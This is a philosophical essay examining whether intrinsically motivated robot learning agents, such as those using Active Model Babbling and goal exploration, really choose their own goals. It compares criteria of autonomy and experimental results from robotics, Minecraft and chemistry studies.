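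The second is harder to judge. Boden asks whether behaviour emerges from self-organising processes or whether someone deliberately prefigured it in the design. Her example of emergence is a simulated flock in which each bird follows three rules: keep a minimum distance, match the neighbours' speed, and move towards their centre. No rule specifies a flock, yet the birds form one and flow around obstacles. The order in which the simulated arm takes up its hand, the stick and the toy is similar, since no rule specifies it either. But the engineers put the toy where the arm could move it only with the stick, so the order is less surprising than the flock. The goal spaces are easier to judge because the engineers specified them outright.

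On the third dimension, the agent changes its preferences among objects but not the formula that produces those preferences. It therefore partly fits Boden's description, though it does not reflect.

Boden, who considers creativity an aspect of human autonomy, also distinguishes two ways people can have new ideas. They can explore an unrecognised part of an existing "conceptual space", or transform one of its dimensions, which makes possible ideas that the old space couldn't have produced. If a goal space is a very simple conceptual space, Active Model Babbling only explores it. Boden counts exploration as a way of being creative, so for her, working in a space one didn't make, as a composer does when writing a fugue, doesn't rule out creativity.

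Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, also rank robots by degree of autonomy, and they discuss this field directly. Their ranking starts with robots that learn to solve assigned tasks, then moves to robots that also choose which task to work on from a predefined set, and then to robots that discover possible goals for themselves. They cite Baranes and Oudeyer's 2013 article as an example of agents that discover and select their own goals. Active Model Babbling fits awkwardly between the last two groups because it has a predefined set of 15 objects but was not given a list of positions for them.

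Pianca and Santucci warn that scales of this kind tend to be arbitrary, and Boden's dimensions show why. The arm in Péré and colleagues' experiment learned its goal space but not its preferences, whereas an Active Model Babbling agent learns preferences within a goal space it did not learn. Ranking them by overall autonomy would require deciding how much a learned goal space is worth compared with a learned preference, and neither program provides a basis for that comparison.

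### Five decisions in one attempt

Combining the two ideas lets us take one decision at a time and ask what determined it, which is more useful than a single scale. For example, suppose a run with the simulated arm uses final positions as targets, and average progress is 0.30 for the magnetic stick, 0.10 for the hand and 0 for everything else. In one attempt, the agent picks the stick, samples the point (0.4, 0.9) and swings the stick towards it.

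The designer's choices, the agent's record of earlier attempts, and the random numbers drawn during this attempt could each have affected a decision. To find out which of them determined it, one can imagine changing one and keeping the other two fixed, for example by rewriting part of the code, swapping in the memory from another run, or drawing the random numbers again.

| Decision | Result in this attempt | Designer | Agent's history | Chance |
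|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Final positions, 31 numbers in all | Settles it | No effect | No effect |
| Which objects get a space | All 15, including the cat | Settles it | No effect | No effect |
| Which object now | Magnetic stick | Wrote the rule | Raised the stick's probability from 7% to 61% | Made the draw |
| Which target | (0.4, 0.9) | Set the bounds | No effect once the agent has picked the stick | Picked the point |
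| Which movement | A stored grip and swing, slightly changed | Fixed the form of movements and the search rule | Supplied the stored movement | Changed the swing |

The 7% in the third row is the probability that an agent picking at random among 15 objects would choose the stick, and the 61% is the probability given by the formula for Active Model Babbling. History therefore has a large effect on which object the agent chooses, but the agent would still pick something else in more than a third of such attempts.

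The movement also depends heavily on history. In one attempt out of five, the agent adds no noise to the movement it has found, so that step involves no chance.

The fourth row is the odd one because the target is the most obvious candidate for the agent's goal, yet what the agent has learned doesn't affect which point it gets. SAGG-RIAC would have a different entry in this row, because it also uses its record to choose within a space.

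The "History" column partly overlaps with the other two, because earlier random draws helped to produce the record and every stored attempt took place in a scene that the engineers had laid out. The whole run can be traced back to the code, the scene and the random numbers, as can any decision by any program, so this gives no reason to treat the choice of object like the choice of what to measure. Swapping the agent's memory for another would change which object it chose but not what was measured.

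As the developers say, no engineer picked the stick or the point for this attempt. But the critics are right about the first two rows of the table, which limit what can happen in the other three.

### Two criteria that rank agents differently

In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it has perceived for itself. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 papers, found that many writers on the governance of AI agents rely on this criterion.

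Joseph Sifakis (2026) proposes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that "the richer the set of goals, the greater the agent's autonomy." A car that can only keep to its lane has limited autonomy, and one that can also overtake and handle intersections has far more.

The two criteria can give different results when an engineer enlarges a hand-made goal space. Suppose the simulated arm's designer adds the angle of each stick to what the agent can aim for. The agent can now try to leave a stick pointing north, so by Sifakis's criterion it has become more autonomous. But the designer knew that sticks have angles worth controlling, and wrote the code to measure them. By Russell and Norvig's criterion, the agent is no more autonomous than before and may be less so, because it now relies on more of its designer's knowledge.

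With a third agent, the order reverses. Imagine one that builds a space of two dimensions from images it has taken itself:

| Agent | By richness of goals | By independence from the designer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions and angles | Most autonomous | Least autonomous, or tied |
| Hand-made positions only | Middle | Second, or tied |
| Small space learned from its own images | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |

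The criteria also give different results when the goal policy changes. If an engineer replaces Random Model Babbling with Active Model Babbling, the set of possible targets stays the same, so richness doesn't change. But experience now influences the choice of object, so the agent relies more on what it has perceived.

Each criterion is incomplete for these agents. Sifakis doesn't say how to measure richness. His examples are kinds of manoeuvre, which one can count, but goal spaces contain infinitely many points, so one would have to count something else, such as objects. The simulated arm's environment contains 15 objects, but the arm can affect only five of them. Sifakis writes of the goals an agent "can pursue", and the arm can pursue a target for the cat even though it has no influence over where the cat goes. If such targets count, an engineer could make the agent more autonomous by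 adding objects it can't affect.

Russell and Norvig's criterion doesn't account for targets chosen by chance, such as the point (0.4, 0.9), which came from neither the designer's knowledge nor the agent's experience. Random targets make an agent more autonomous if autonomy only requires that it not rely on its designer, but not if it has to rely on its own experience.

The relational view explains why two sensible criteria can conflict like this. Sifakis is interested in systems that provide services with little or no human intervention, and a car that can handle intersections needs its driver less often. Richness therefore roughly measures independence from the system's user, while Russell and Norvig's criterion measures independence from its builder. In Castelfranchi's terms, the two criteria have different Ys, so an agent can gain on one and lose on the other.

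### Which decision makes a goal one's own

A critic can accept every entry in the table of five decisions and still ask whether the agent sets its own goals. The critic would object that listing the decisions avoids this question, because someone still has to say which of the five counts as setting a goal.

Michael Luck, Mark d'Inverno and Steve Munroe, in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, provide the basis for a strong version of this objection. They treat independence as a matter of degree that depends on the other party, but autonomy as absolute, since an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. An agent that needs someone's help to achieve a goal is less independent, but the goal is still its own. On this view, the table shows how independent the agent is in various respects, but not whether it is autonomous.

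Castelfranchi can't dismiss the objection, because he doesn't treat all decisions as equal either. In his slides, he calls having one's own goals the "complete/deep/true form" of autonomy. He also lists sources of goals, including a fixed set of motives that an engineer designed. Learning progress would fit there. But the list doesn't settle whether a goal that arises from an engineered motive is the agent's own, which is what the developers and the critics disagree about.

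The absolute view also has a weak point. Luck and his co-authors call autonomy absolute, but they add in brackets that they are ignoring possible degrees of goal generation. Active Model Babbling is difficult to classify precisely because of those degrees. The agent generates the target in the sense that its program produces the point, but it doesn't determine what kind of thing a target can be. Someone who insists on a yes or no has to decide how much goal generation is enough, and will then need something like the table.

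A defender of the relational view can also reply that people are just as unspecific when they talk about choosing their own goals. Suppose a doctoral student says that she chose her research topic. Her funder had limited the money to malaria research, her supervisor had suggested working on drug resistance, and she picked the gene. She chose her topic compared with a student whose supervisor assigned the gene, but she hardly did compared with someone who left chemistry to start a new field. Once we know who decided what, it would be odd to insist that there is a further fact about whether she *really* chose it. If ordinary choices don't need such a fact, it is unfair to demand one for robots.

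This reply accounts well for choosing a goal but less well for owning one. The student could have turned down the gene, changed supervisors or left research, and we assume this when we call the topic hers. The table lists no comparable option for the agent, which cannot turn down a target. Haselager ties ownership to the body's effort to keep itself stable, so on that view even a complete list of who decided what would leave out what makes a goal one's own.

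The relational view can therefore settle the complaint that an engineer chose the features, because the developers agree that an engineer did. The complaint that the robot has nothing at stake remains unsettled, because it isn't about any of the five decisions.

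## Whether fixing the outcome space already fixes the goals

The developers and their critics can both be right about who sets the robots' goals, because a designer can "set" a target in at least three senses:

- Listing it means writing down the target itself, for instance in a file that the agent works through.
- Covering it means writing a rule that has the target among its possible results.
- Foreseeing it means expecting the agent to pursue this target, or at least one very like it.

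Listing, foreseeing and choosing targets are separate acts, and a designer can do one without the others. An engineer who fills a file with 10,000 random ball positions and never opens it has listed targets without foreseeing any of them. Someone who runs a simulation twice with the same sequence of random numbers can foresee every target in the second run without having chosen any of them.

### What the ball formula covers

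The richer version of the ball example scores attempts with the formula

R_g = α·exp(−||d_g − d₁||²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

The outcome consists of the ball's displacement d₁, the robot's distance from the walls d₂ and the energy it used d₃. In the 2017 preprint, Forestier and colleagues write a target as (d_g, α, β), where ([1, 1], 0, 1) means staying away from the walls. This notation covers infinitely many targets because d_g, α and β can vary continuously.

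Some of these targets express the same goal. When α is 0, the first term disappears and d_g has no effect on the score. Any attempt therefore gets the same score under ([1, 1], 0, 1) as under ([5, −3], 0, 1), and with either target the robot would just be staying away from the walls.

Infinitely many goals remain, but they all concern the same three measurements. Suppose the ball moves by the same amount in two attempts, and the robot keeps the same distance from the walls and uses the same energy, but in one attempt the robot circles the ball before pushing it. Both attempts get the same score whatever the target, so no choice of d_g, α and β could make the robot aim to circle the ball. In general, an outcome space limits the goals because a goal can only distinguish between attempts that have different outcomes.

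Within that limit, the engineer still has to decide what form the goals take. The engineer could keep the same three measurements but replace the formula with the plain distance between target and outcome. A target would then be four numbers, such as a displacement of (1, 0), a wall distance of 0.3 and an energy of 2. The robot would lose points for using less energy than 2, and it could also aim to pass close to a wall. The original formula never penalises saving energy or rewards passing close to a wall, as long as the weights aren't negative. The outcome space is the same in both cases but the goals are different, so fixing the outcome space doesn't fix the goals.

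Nor does writing a formula mean foreseeing what it will reward. Take the target ([1, 1], 0.5, 0), which means moving the ball by [1, 1] while using little energy, and compare a perfect push with standing still:

| Attempt | Score for the ball | Score for saving energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect push using 1 unit of energy | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Perfect push using 2 units of energy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
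| Standing still | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

If the push takes 2 units of energy, the robot scores better by leaving the ball alone. With these weights, this happens whenever the number of units of energy needed is greater than the number of units of distance the ball should travel, so it depends on the units the engineer chooses. Forestier and colleagues describe the target as a problem about moving the ball and don't discuss this case. An engineer could easily write the formula without noticing that it sometimes favors leaving the ball alone.

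### Which sense each side needs

The developers claim that nobody gives the agent a particular target. This only requires that nobody listed the target, which is true of the targets that the robots sample during practice. It would be harder to show that the designer didn't foresee the goals, because anyone who reads the formula knows that the robot will try to move the ball, avoid the walls or save energy, even though they can't predict the exact numbers.

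The critics' argument works only if the engineer sets every target that the formula covers. But when a teacher tells her class to write about any animal, her instruction covers axolotls, and we wouldn't normally say that she set axolotls as the topic. She set the assignment, and a pupil chose the topic. A critic might reply that the pupil likes axolotls, whereas the robot only draws a random point. That is a fair difference, but it concerns what the pupil and the robot contribute to the choice, and the teacher's instruction still covers the topic in the same way as the engineer's formula covers the target.

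Some agents learn their goal spaces instead of being given them. The 2022 article by Forestier and colleagues mentions several, including a system that learned how to represent its goals while it explored Lenia, a simulated world of self-organising patterns. The designers of such a system don't choose the features and may not be able to predict them, but they do write a rule that covers every target, which is to learn features from the data and then draw a point. A critic who thinks that covering every target is enough to set the goals would have to say that these designers set them too. It would then make no difference whether an engineer had defined the space in advance.

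A critic can more plausibly claim that the designer set the *kinds* of goal by choosing features with certain skills in mind. The developers could accept this, since it leaves the particular target open. How much the designer has settled depends on how much the choice of space affects what a robot learns, which experiments can help determine.

### One space or fifteen

Forestier and colleagues compared their usual agents, which have a separate goal space for each object, with agents that have one undivided space for everything. For the simulated arm, both kinds measured the same 31 numbers. A target in the undivided space specifies a final position for the hand, the sticks, the toys, the black squares, the cat and the dog, whereas a target in a stick's space specifies two numbers and leaves the other 29 open.

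An agent with the undivided space can aim to put a stick next to a toy, which is impossible with separate spaces. But only an agent with separate spaces can aim to move the stick regardless of where the cat goes.

The table gives the median share of possible positions that each object had reached by the end of the runs. For the Minecraft blocks, it gives the share of possible combinations of broken and unbroken blocks.

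| | Random movements | One undivided space | Separate spaces, random object | Separate spaces, object chosen by learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm: magnetic stick | 0% | 11% | 36% | 61% |
| Simulated arm: magnetic toy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Minecraft: pickaxe | 6% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Minecraft: blocks | 3% | 11% | 77% | 84% |
| Physical robot: hand | 24% | 21% | 24% | 23% |
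| Physical robot: left joystick | 4.7% | 0.1% | 18% | 22% |
| Physical robot: right joystick | 0.9% | 0% | 11% | 18% |

With the undivided space, the physical robot explored almost nothing except its own hand. It moved the left joystick to fewer positions than a robot that moved randomly, so an unsuitable set of targets can be worse than none.

An undivided space is so difficult partly because 20 of the 31 numbers in the simulated arm's outcome describe objects that the arm can't affect. A random target will therefore almost always require something impossible, such as moving a black square. When the agent searches its memory for the attempt nearest to the target, the squares don't distort the search, because they add the same error to every attempt. The cat and the dog do distort it, since the agent may choose a movement partly because the dog was in the right place when the arm last made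 it.

The agents with the undivided space also chose all their targets at random and used ordinary mutation instead of stepping-stone-preserving mutation, so the difference between 11% and 61% isn't due to the space alone.

The agents that picked objects at random reached 36%, so learning progress can't explain the difference in this comparison, but mutation could. With ordinary mutation, agents that had separate spaces and chose by learning progress reached only 13%, close to the 11% for the undivided space, although the article doesn't compare the two figures. For this stick, dividing the space may have achieved little without the new mutation.

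It doesn't follow that the mutation accounts for the whole improvement. The mutation requires a target for a particular object, because it is based on the moment when that object started to move. A target in the undivided space covers every object at once, so the engineers would have had to change the mutation to use it there. Separate spaces may be useful partly because they make this mutation possible. Forestier and colleagues compared the two mutations only on the simulated arm, so it is unclear how much of the physical robot's trouble with the joysticks came from its goal space.

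They also write that, for the agents with separate spaces, "no 'expert knowledge' has been given to the algorithm". But someone had to know which of the 31 numbers belong to the same object, which is obvious to a person looking at the scene but not from a list of numbers. The designers therefore contributed the division into objects, even though that division doesn't specify any target.

### Final positions or whole paths

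The choice between final positions and whole paths matters most for the joysticks, because they spring back when the robot lets go.

Suppose the engineers had used final positions, with the rest position of the joystick at 0. Once the joystick has sprung back, its outcome is 0 whether the robot pushed it hard to the right or never touched it. For a target g, every attempt then scores −||g||, and when the robot compares a new attempt with an old one, it gets

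progress = −||g|| − (−||g||) = 0

The robot could push the joystick in every direction for 20,000 attempts without recording any progress, as if the joystick were a black square. It would have a goal space for the joystick but could never get better at anything in it. The ball would be difficult too, because its arena slopes slightly and the ball rolls back towards the centre.

When the outcome is a path, it contains the joystick's position at several moments during the movement. If the robot pushes the joystick 0.6 to the right, one of those positions may be 0.6, even though the last is 0. Different pushes then have different outcomes, and the robot can learn to produce the one it is aiming for.

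The engineers could choose the right encoding because they knew how joysticks behave. They foresaw the kind of thing the robot might learn, but not the particular pushes it would aim for.

With the simulated arm, the sticks and toys don't spring back during an attempt, so both encodings work. Agents that aimed for final positions explored slightly more of the magnetic stick's space. For the magnetic toy, the two groups had similar medians, but the results of agents that aimed for final positions varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 8.6 for agents that aimed for paths. The test counted how many different final positions the objects reached, which favors agents that aimed for final positions.

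Forestier and colleagues describe a trade-off in having agents aim for paths. These agents try a wider variety of movements, so they more often discover objects that are hard to move, but they then take longer to explore each one because there are so many paths to practise.

### What the oil-droplet robot found

The 2022 article recommends goal exploration especially when the user doesn't know, or can't easily specify, the targets or the intermediate steps towards them. Scientific experiments are often like this. In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*, Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020) used the method to study oil droplets that move and divide in water. Chemists are interested in these droplets partly as simple models of early cells.

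In each experiment, a robot mixed four oils, placed four droplets of the mixture in a dish and filmed them for 90 seconds. The program could vary only the proportions of the oils. The researchers specified two outcomes, the droplets' average speed and average number, because these seemed interesting in themselves and resembled how simple organisms move and replicate.

The program picked a random combination of speed and number as its target, without using learning progress. It then fitted a model to the results so far, worked out which recipe was most likely to produce the target, and tested that recipe. Grizou and colleagues compared this with choosing recipes at random. They ran each method three times at about 27°C, with 1,000 experiments per run.

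With random targets, the robot covered 73.4% of the observable space on average, compared with 22.5% for random recipes (p = 0.039). It needed 128 experiments to produce as much variety as random recipes did in 1,000. As with Baranes and Oudeyer's arm, many targets were impossible, but trying to reach them still produced useful results.

The robot had no way of aiming for the most important finding. The researchers expected the three runs in their first set to look roughly the same, but the third, unlike the first two, produced no experiments with droplets faster than 5 millimetres per second. They checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, among other things, and decided that the most likely cause was a change in room temperature, which nobody had recorded or controlled.

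They then repeated both methods at two temperatures and counted the experiments in which the droplets moved faster than 3 millimetres per second:

| | At 22.6°C | At 27.0°C | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 93 | 395 | 0.005 |
| Random recipes | 19 | 29 | 0.22 |

Grizou and colleagues conclude that they could not have noticed the effect without goal exploration. The figures support the slightly weaker claim that the effect would have been much easier to overlook without it. The number also rose by about half with random recipes, and three runs at each temperature are too few to show that a longer random search would have missed the difference.

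The discovery lay partly outside the outcome space. Speed was one of the two outcomes, so the slower droplets showed up in the robot's data. Temperature was neither an outcome nor something the program could vary. The program could aim for fast droplets, but not for droplets whose speed depends on temperature, because each target describes a single experiment and that dependence appears only across several. The program also started every run with no data, so it couldn't have compared the third run with the first two.

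People made that comparison and then ran further experiments between 20°C and 30°C. They found that one recipe made the droplets speed up, slow down and speed up again, with both peaks in speed coming earlier in warmer dishes. They attribute this to the different rates at which the oils dissolve.

A robot can discover something unexpected while pursuing only expected goals. The droplet robot's targets were all combinations of speed and number, as the researchers knew beforehand, but they hadn't foreseen how the droplets would respond to temperature. This discovery shows that a robot with a hand-made outcome space can find things its designers didn't expect, but it isn't evidence that the robot set itself a surprising goal. Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of outcomes may have introduced a human bias that limits discoveries, and they want a future version to construct its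 outcomes from the videos.

### Broader measures

Researchers still use predefined measures, but the measures can be less specific than the position of a stick. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) explored a relative of Lenia in which the total amount of simulated matter stays constant. Earlier searches in Lenia had looked for individual patterns. Michel and colleagues wanted to know what happens when many patterns interact, so they measured properties of the whole simulation.

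One of these is the compression ratio, which reflects how much smaller a computer can make a description of the simulation by exploiting its regularities. Two simulations can have the same compression ratio and look nothing alike. In the ball example, this overlap was a limitation because the robot couldn't aim for differences that its measurements missed. Here it can be an advantage, because patterns that nobody has imagined can meet the same target. The researchers know the program will look for a certain compression ratio, but they may have little idea what it will find.

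They also ran the simulations they had collected at six spatial scales and for seven lengths of time. In the larger simulations, they found forms of organisation with no counterpart at the original scale. As with the droplets, the program produced varied results, and people then investigated them in a way the program couldn't have chosen.

*AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* applies goal exploration to gene regulatory networks, the systems through which genes switch one another on and off. The study looks for states that a network reaches reliably even when disturbed, and calls them "goal states". These differ from the exploration program's targets, which the network may never reach, and they can include states that nobody targeted. Choosing what to measure affects which goal states researchers can detect, but the states depend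 on how the genes interact.

In the study's published *Author Response*, a reviewer objects that comparing the method with random search reveals little about how many of the true goal states it found, and points out that one could calculate these states directly for a few simple networks. Similarly, the droplet figures of 73.4% and 22.5% show that one method found more than the other within a space of speeds and numbers, but not how much the robot missed in features it wasn't measuring, such as the droplets' shape.

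### Variety and number

One can also ask whether a predefined space leaves an agent enough to choose from. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person needs an adequate range of options to live autonomously, and that the variety of those options matters more than their number. Someone who can choose among hundreds of identical houses in identical surroundings has less choice than someone who can choose between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

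Raz was writing about people, so applying his idea to robots extends it. But it suggests that goal spaces are better compared by the kinds of target they contain than by the number of points. If an engineer enlarges the area in which the wheeled robot can push its ball, the robot has more positions to aim for, but they are all the same kind of target. If the engineer adds the noise the ball makes to the goal space, the robot can aim for a new kind. By this standard, the weighted ball formula also offers more than a space of ball positions alone, although both contain infinitely many targets.

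Including more outcomes adds little useful variety unless the agent can reach them. The simulated arm's ten distractors, for example, add almost nothing. The physical robot with the undivided space had targets for all its objects, but in practice it explored only its hand. The outcomes a designer includes are therefore a poor guide to the variety an agent has, which also depends on what the agent can do and how the designer organises the space.

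Raz also thought the options should include some with lasting importance as well as trivial ones. He gives the example of a man trapped in a pit for the rest of his life with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat or whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more significant, so Raz doesn't consider his life autonomous. The robots are in a similar position whatever their goal spaces contain, since each target guides a single attempt.

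But the man in the pit does decide for himself when to eat, even though his options are few and trivial. An inadequate range of options can therefore make a life less autonomous without someone else making the choices. If the same applies to robots, a critic can fairly complain that a hand-made space gives a robot too little variety, but this doesn't show that the designer set the targets the robot chooses.

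## What choosing which target, and when, adds to random picking

The man in the pit has a reason to eat when he is hungry, but if he has two identical apples, he has no reason to start with one instead of the other. In the terms of *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, he *chooses* when to eat but *picks* an apple. On their definition, people choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" (quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*), and they pick when they are indifferent.

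Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser wrote about people, so applying their distinction between picking and choosing to robots extends it. An Active Model Babbling agent chooses an object because its progress estimates favour some objects over others. It then picks a target for that object, because nothing in its program favours one point over another. A Random Model Babbling agent picks both the object and the target. If choosing adds anything to picking, comparing these two agents should show it.

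### How much of an attempt the agent chooses

Even the choice of object involves some random picking. When the stick had a 61% chance of selection, that probability came from progress, but a random draw determined which object the agent practised with. An agent that always practised with the object showing the most progress would fit the definition better, but it would never return to a toy it had once failed to move.

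It is less clear that an agent drawing a target is in the position of someone facing two identical apples. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Richard Pettigrew explains that people often pick between things that differ. The differences between two cans of soup may not matter to a shopper, or she may not know about them. But the differences between two targets for the stick can matter a great deal, since one may be far out of reach and the other just beyond those the arm has already reached. The agent's memory contains evidence about this, but the program doesn't use it when drawing a target. SAGG-RIAC uses such evidence to favour some regions, and picks only the exact point within a region. Two agents with similar records can therefore differ in how much of a target they choose rather than pick.

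It is also doubtful whether an Active Model Babbling agent is indifferent between targets. According to an abstract in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, the issue of Social Research containing the 1977 paper, theorists usually add indifference to a person's preferences to make them complete, so that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The agent has no preferences among targets to complete. It picks in the sense that no reason determines which target it gets, but it hasn't compared the targets and found them equally good.

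According to Pettigrew, people who face many such ties often make a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. A shopper might decide always to take the left-hand can. The robot's engineer made this decision for it by writing a program that draws every target with equal probability.

Jon Elster, in his Tanner Lectures, adds that before a lottery can start, someone has to decide which option heads stands for. They can't keep using more lotteries to decide this, so at some stage they have to pick. Similarly, an engineer has to decide how the computer's random numbers map to points in the goal space. If the engineer had reversed left and right, the robot would have got different targets, but its chances of getting each kind would have stayed the same. This lends the critics very little support, because the engineer had no more reason to prefer one mapping than the robot had to prefer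 one point.

Picking a target doesn't have to make it less the agent's own, either. A can of soup is the shopper's purchase even if she just took the nearest one. In an abstract, Ullmann-Margalit goes much further and suggests that picking may underlie "what we are". But the shopper usually has a reason to buy soup, and only the particular can is arbitrary. Active Model Babbling is similar, because the agent's progress favours practising with the stick but the particular point is arbitrary. In Random Model Babbling, the agent's record doesn't favour any object or any point.

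### A reason or only a cause

The comparison with the shopper assumes that progress gives the agent a reason for its choice. One could object that progress is only a number that makes one target more likely to be drawn than another.

According to *The Concept of Picking*, someone whose reasons have run out has to fall back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". A random number fits this description because it has nothing to do with whether the stick is worth practising with. The progress estimate is also a cause, but it is related to a reason to practise with it. If the agent has recently been getting better at moving the stick, more practice will probably help.

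That doesn't yet make it the *agent's* reason. Smoke is a good reason to leave a building, and it causes a smoke detector to sound, but the detector has no reason for sounding. The agent, by contrast, compares progress on one object with progress on others, revises the comparison after new attempts and stops favouring an object once practice no longer helps. Its choices therefore follow the reason over time instead of just being triggered by it.

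But people who act for a reason can often ask whether it is a good one. The agent can't check the formula it uses to measure progress, so it has no way to discover when the formula shows progress in a large space where there has been none. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a wrong forecast still acts for a reason despite the mistake, but she could check the forecast next time.

*The Act of Choice* offers a less demanding standard. It argues that people need to choose because they often can't judge what is best, and that choosing still differs from random picking because people often use abilities in choosing. The paper is about free will in humans, but part of its description fits the agent well. At the start of a run in Minecraft, the agent has no way to know that the pickaxe will lead to further progress and the shovel won't, so it relies on an estimate of its own improvement. If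 making such estimates counts as an ability, its selection of an object is closer to choosing than to picking. By a stricter standard, which requires the agent to recognise progress as a reason, it isn't choosing.

### Four ways of deciding what to practise

Forestier and colleagues compared agents that picked an object at random, and agents that chose one by learning progress, with the two controls in which engineers decided what the agent practised. One control always practised with the hardest object, such as the cart in Minecraft or the ball for the physical robot. The other followed the hand-made order, which left out the distractors. For the physical robot, this order was the hand, the left joystick, the right joystick, the toy robot, the ball, the light and the sound.

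The table gives medians. The numbers of runs are in the same order as the columns.

| | Hardest object only | Random object | Object chosen by progress | Hand-made order | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm: positions reached with the magnetic stick | 0% | 36% | 61% | 67% | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Minecraft: number of different outcomes for the cart | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 | 20, 42, 42, 20 |
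| Minecraft: cart targets hit in a test | 0% | 9% | 11% | 17% | 20, 42, 42, 20 |
| Physical robot: positions reached with the right joystick | 0.4% | 11% | 18% | 17% | 6, 16, 23, 12 |

Agents that practised only with the hardest object, the cart, learned almost nothing. Until the cart has moved, every stored attempt has the same outcome for it. Searching these attempts therefore can't identify a good starting movement for a cart target, and the agent does no better than one that moves at random. Forestier and colleagues conclude that even an engineer who cares about only one skill should let the agent practise others, because they may be steps towards it.

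Choosing by progress generally produced more variety than picking at random. In Minecraft, the difference was statistically significant for the agent's own position, both tools, the blocks and the cart. On the physical robot, it was significant for both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound. But individual runs varied widely. In Minecraft, the middle half of the agents that picked objects at random produced 5 to 409 different outcomes for the cart, while the middle half of those that chose by progress produced 56 to 886. These ranges overlap, so an agent that picked at random could easily do better than one that chose by progress.

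The advantage was also smaller in the test with 1,000 cart targets, where a hit meant the cart ended up within 0.05 of the target on a scale from −1 to 1. The agents that chose by progress had produced more than twice as many different outcomes during practice, but they hit only 11% of the targets, compared with 9% for those that picked at random. This difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), which Forestier and colleagues think may be due to randomness in the environment. An agent can also move the cart to many places without being able to repeat the movements reliably. With the pickaxe, the agents that chose by progress hit 45% of the test targets, compared with 40% for random picking, a significant difference.

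The hand-made order did at least as well as choosing by progress in the two simulated settings. In Minecraft, it had the highest median for every object. On the physical robot, the agents that chose by progress did significantly better with the right joystick and the sound, although the joystick medians differed by only one percentage point. This may be because a fixed order moves on at a set time, even if the robot is still improving, and never returns to an earlier object.

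An agent's efficient learning doesn't show that its goals are its own. The agents with the hand-made order also learned efficiently, but an engineer decided what they would practise with and when, and their developers call them extrinsically motivated. The comparison does show that the agent's own record can replace much of the engineer's knowledge. To write the order by hand, the engineers had to know which objects the agent could affect and which of them led to others. Active Model Babbling did nearly as well, and sometimes better, without being given this information.

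### When some of the targets are worthless

Forestier and colleagues also ran the simulated arm without its ten distractors, and random picking then worked about as well as choosing by progress. With the distractors present, agents that picked at random explored much less, while those that chose by progress showed no significant decline. They ran each kind of agent 100 times in each version of the environment.

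A rough calculation shows why. When ten of the 15 objects are distractors, an agent that picks objects at random spends about 67,000 of its 100,000 attempts on things it can't affect. An agent that has measured no progress with any distractor returns to one only through the random part of its rule, which accounts for a fifth of its selections. The chance of getting a distractor is then

0.2 × 10/15 ≈ 13%

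or about 13,000 attempts in 100,000. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the cat and the dog can show a little progress by chance and the agent needs time to find out what it can move.

Without distractors, the agent can learn to move every remaining object. It doesn't lose much by practising with the toy when the stick would have been slightly better, especially since it also stores what happened to the stick during that attempt.

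The other settings fit this explanation, although they differ from the simulated arm in many ways. In Minecraft, only three of the eight goal spaces were for distractors, and choosing by progress raised the median for the pickaxe by 10 percentage points. For the stick, where two thirds of the spaces were wasted, it raised the median by 25 points.

The designers added the distractors to make exploration harder and could just as easily have left them out. In a real kitchen or workshop, nobody would know in advance which of the things a robot can see are worth practising with. Letting the agent choose is most useful there, because its choices can make up for a designer's poor selection of goal spaces. Developers can give this practical reason for letting it choose without claiming that the resulting goals belong to the agent.

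### Whether a history makes the order its own

The best argument for ownership may come from how practice changes during a run, since agents with the same program can take up an object at different times. The two Minecraft agents, for example, found the cart after about 14,000 and 26,000 episodes. Before that, they recorded no progress with the cart and aimed for it only when the random part of the rule selected it. With eight goal spaces, this happens in 0.2/8, or 2.5%, of episodes. In the 12,000 episodes between the two discoveries, the second agent would therefore have aimed for the cart about 300 times without moving it, while the first was already making progress and practising with it more often.

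Each agent's practice changed because of something that had happened in its own run. This alone doesn't make the order the agent's own. The course of a river also depends on its history, because water flows where earlier water has cut a channel, but the river hasn't set itself a route. It helps to compare where the differences between runs come from:

| How the agent gets its object | Does the order of practice differ between runs? | What makes it differ |
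|---|---|---|
| Hand-made order | No | Nothing, since the engineers fixed it |
| Random picking | Yes | The random numbers |
| Learning progress | Yes | The random numbers and the results of earlier attempts |

Only an agent that uses learning progress changes what it practises in response to a discovery. An agent with the hand-made order starts practising with the magnetic stick after 20,000 attempts, whether it discovers the stick early or late. An agent that picks at random gives the cart only one eighth of its practice, even after discovering it.

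Unlike the river, this agent uses its history to work out where practice has been helping. That is a better reason to call the order its own than the mere fact that it depends on the past.

The first Minecraft agent found the cart sooner because of lucky random numbers, not better decisions, so a critic might say it didn't earn its early start. But people's interests often begin with luck too. Someone may take up climbing because a friend had a spare place on a course, and we still regard climbing as her own interest if she carries on because she enjoys it. The agent at least carries on because it is improving.

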